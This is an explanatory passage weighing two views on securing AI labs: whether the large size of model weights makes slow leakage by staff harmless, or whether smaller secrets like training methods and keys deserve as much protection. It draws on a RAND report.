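One position is that companies can accept slow leakage by people when protecting model weights. Engineers have to look at screens to do their jobs, and no practical rule can stop them from remembering what they see. If weights can leave only through a person's memory or typing, a terabyte is safe for thousands of years, so the company can concentrate on drives, cameras and network connections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that the size of the weights makes it impractical to steal a full set through conversations, visible screens or similar channels.

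The opposing view is that this reasoning draws attention to the wrong secrets. A company that sets its limits by the size of its largest file will build alarms for large transfers, which a theft like Ding's will not trigger. The RAND report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important ideas in AI are among the easiest to pass on, so protecting a few large files may leave much of a company's advantage exposed.

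The two positions are compatible on security, since typing can be too slow to steal a checkpoint but fast enough to steal a key. They differ on budgets and on how much inconvenience staff should accept. The RAND report allows a company to choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Critics of size-based limits would worry about this choice.

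Whether a model's weights or its training method deserves more protection depends partly on who might steal them. A criminal group with a few servers could use stolen weights immediately but could do little with a better training method. A rival developer with its own data centres might gain more from the method, which could improve every model it trained afterwards.

Many of the same controls protect both model weights and know-how. Banning removable drives, restricting the clipboard and keeping phones out of research areas make it harder to steal a checkpoint, an adapter or a design document. The disagreement is about measures that do a lot to protect know-how but little to protect weights, such as dividing researchers into compartments, reviewing their publications and restricting their travel. These are among the most disruptive measures in the RAND report, and knowing the size of a checkpoint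 doesn't help to decide whether they are worthwhile.
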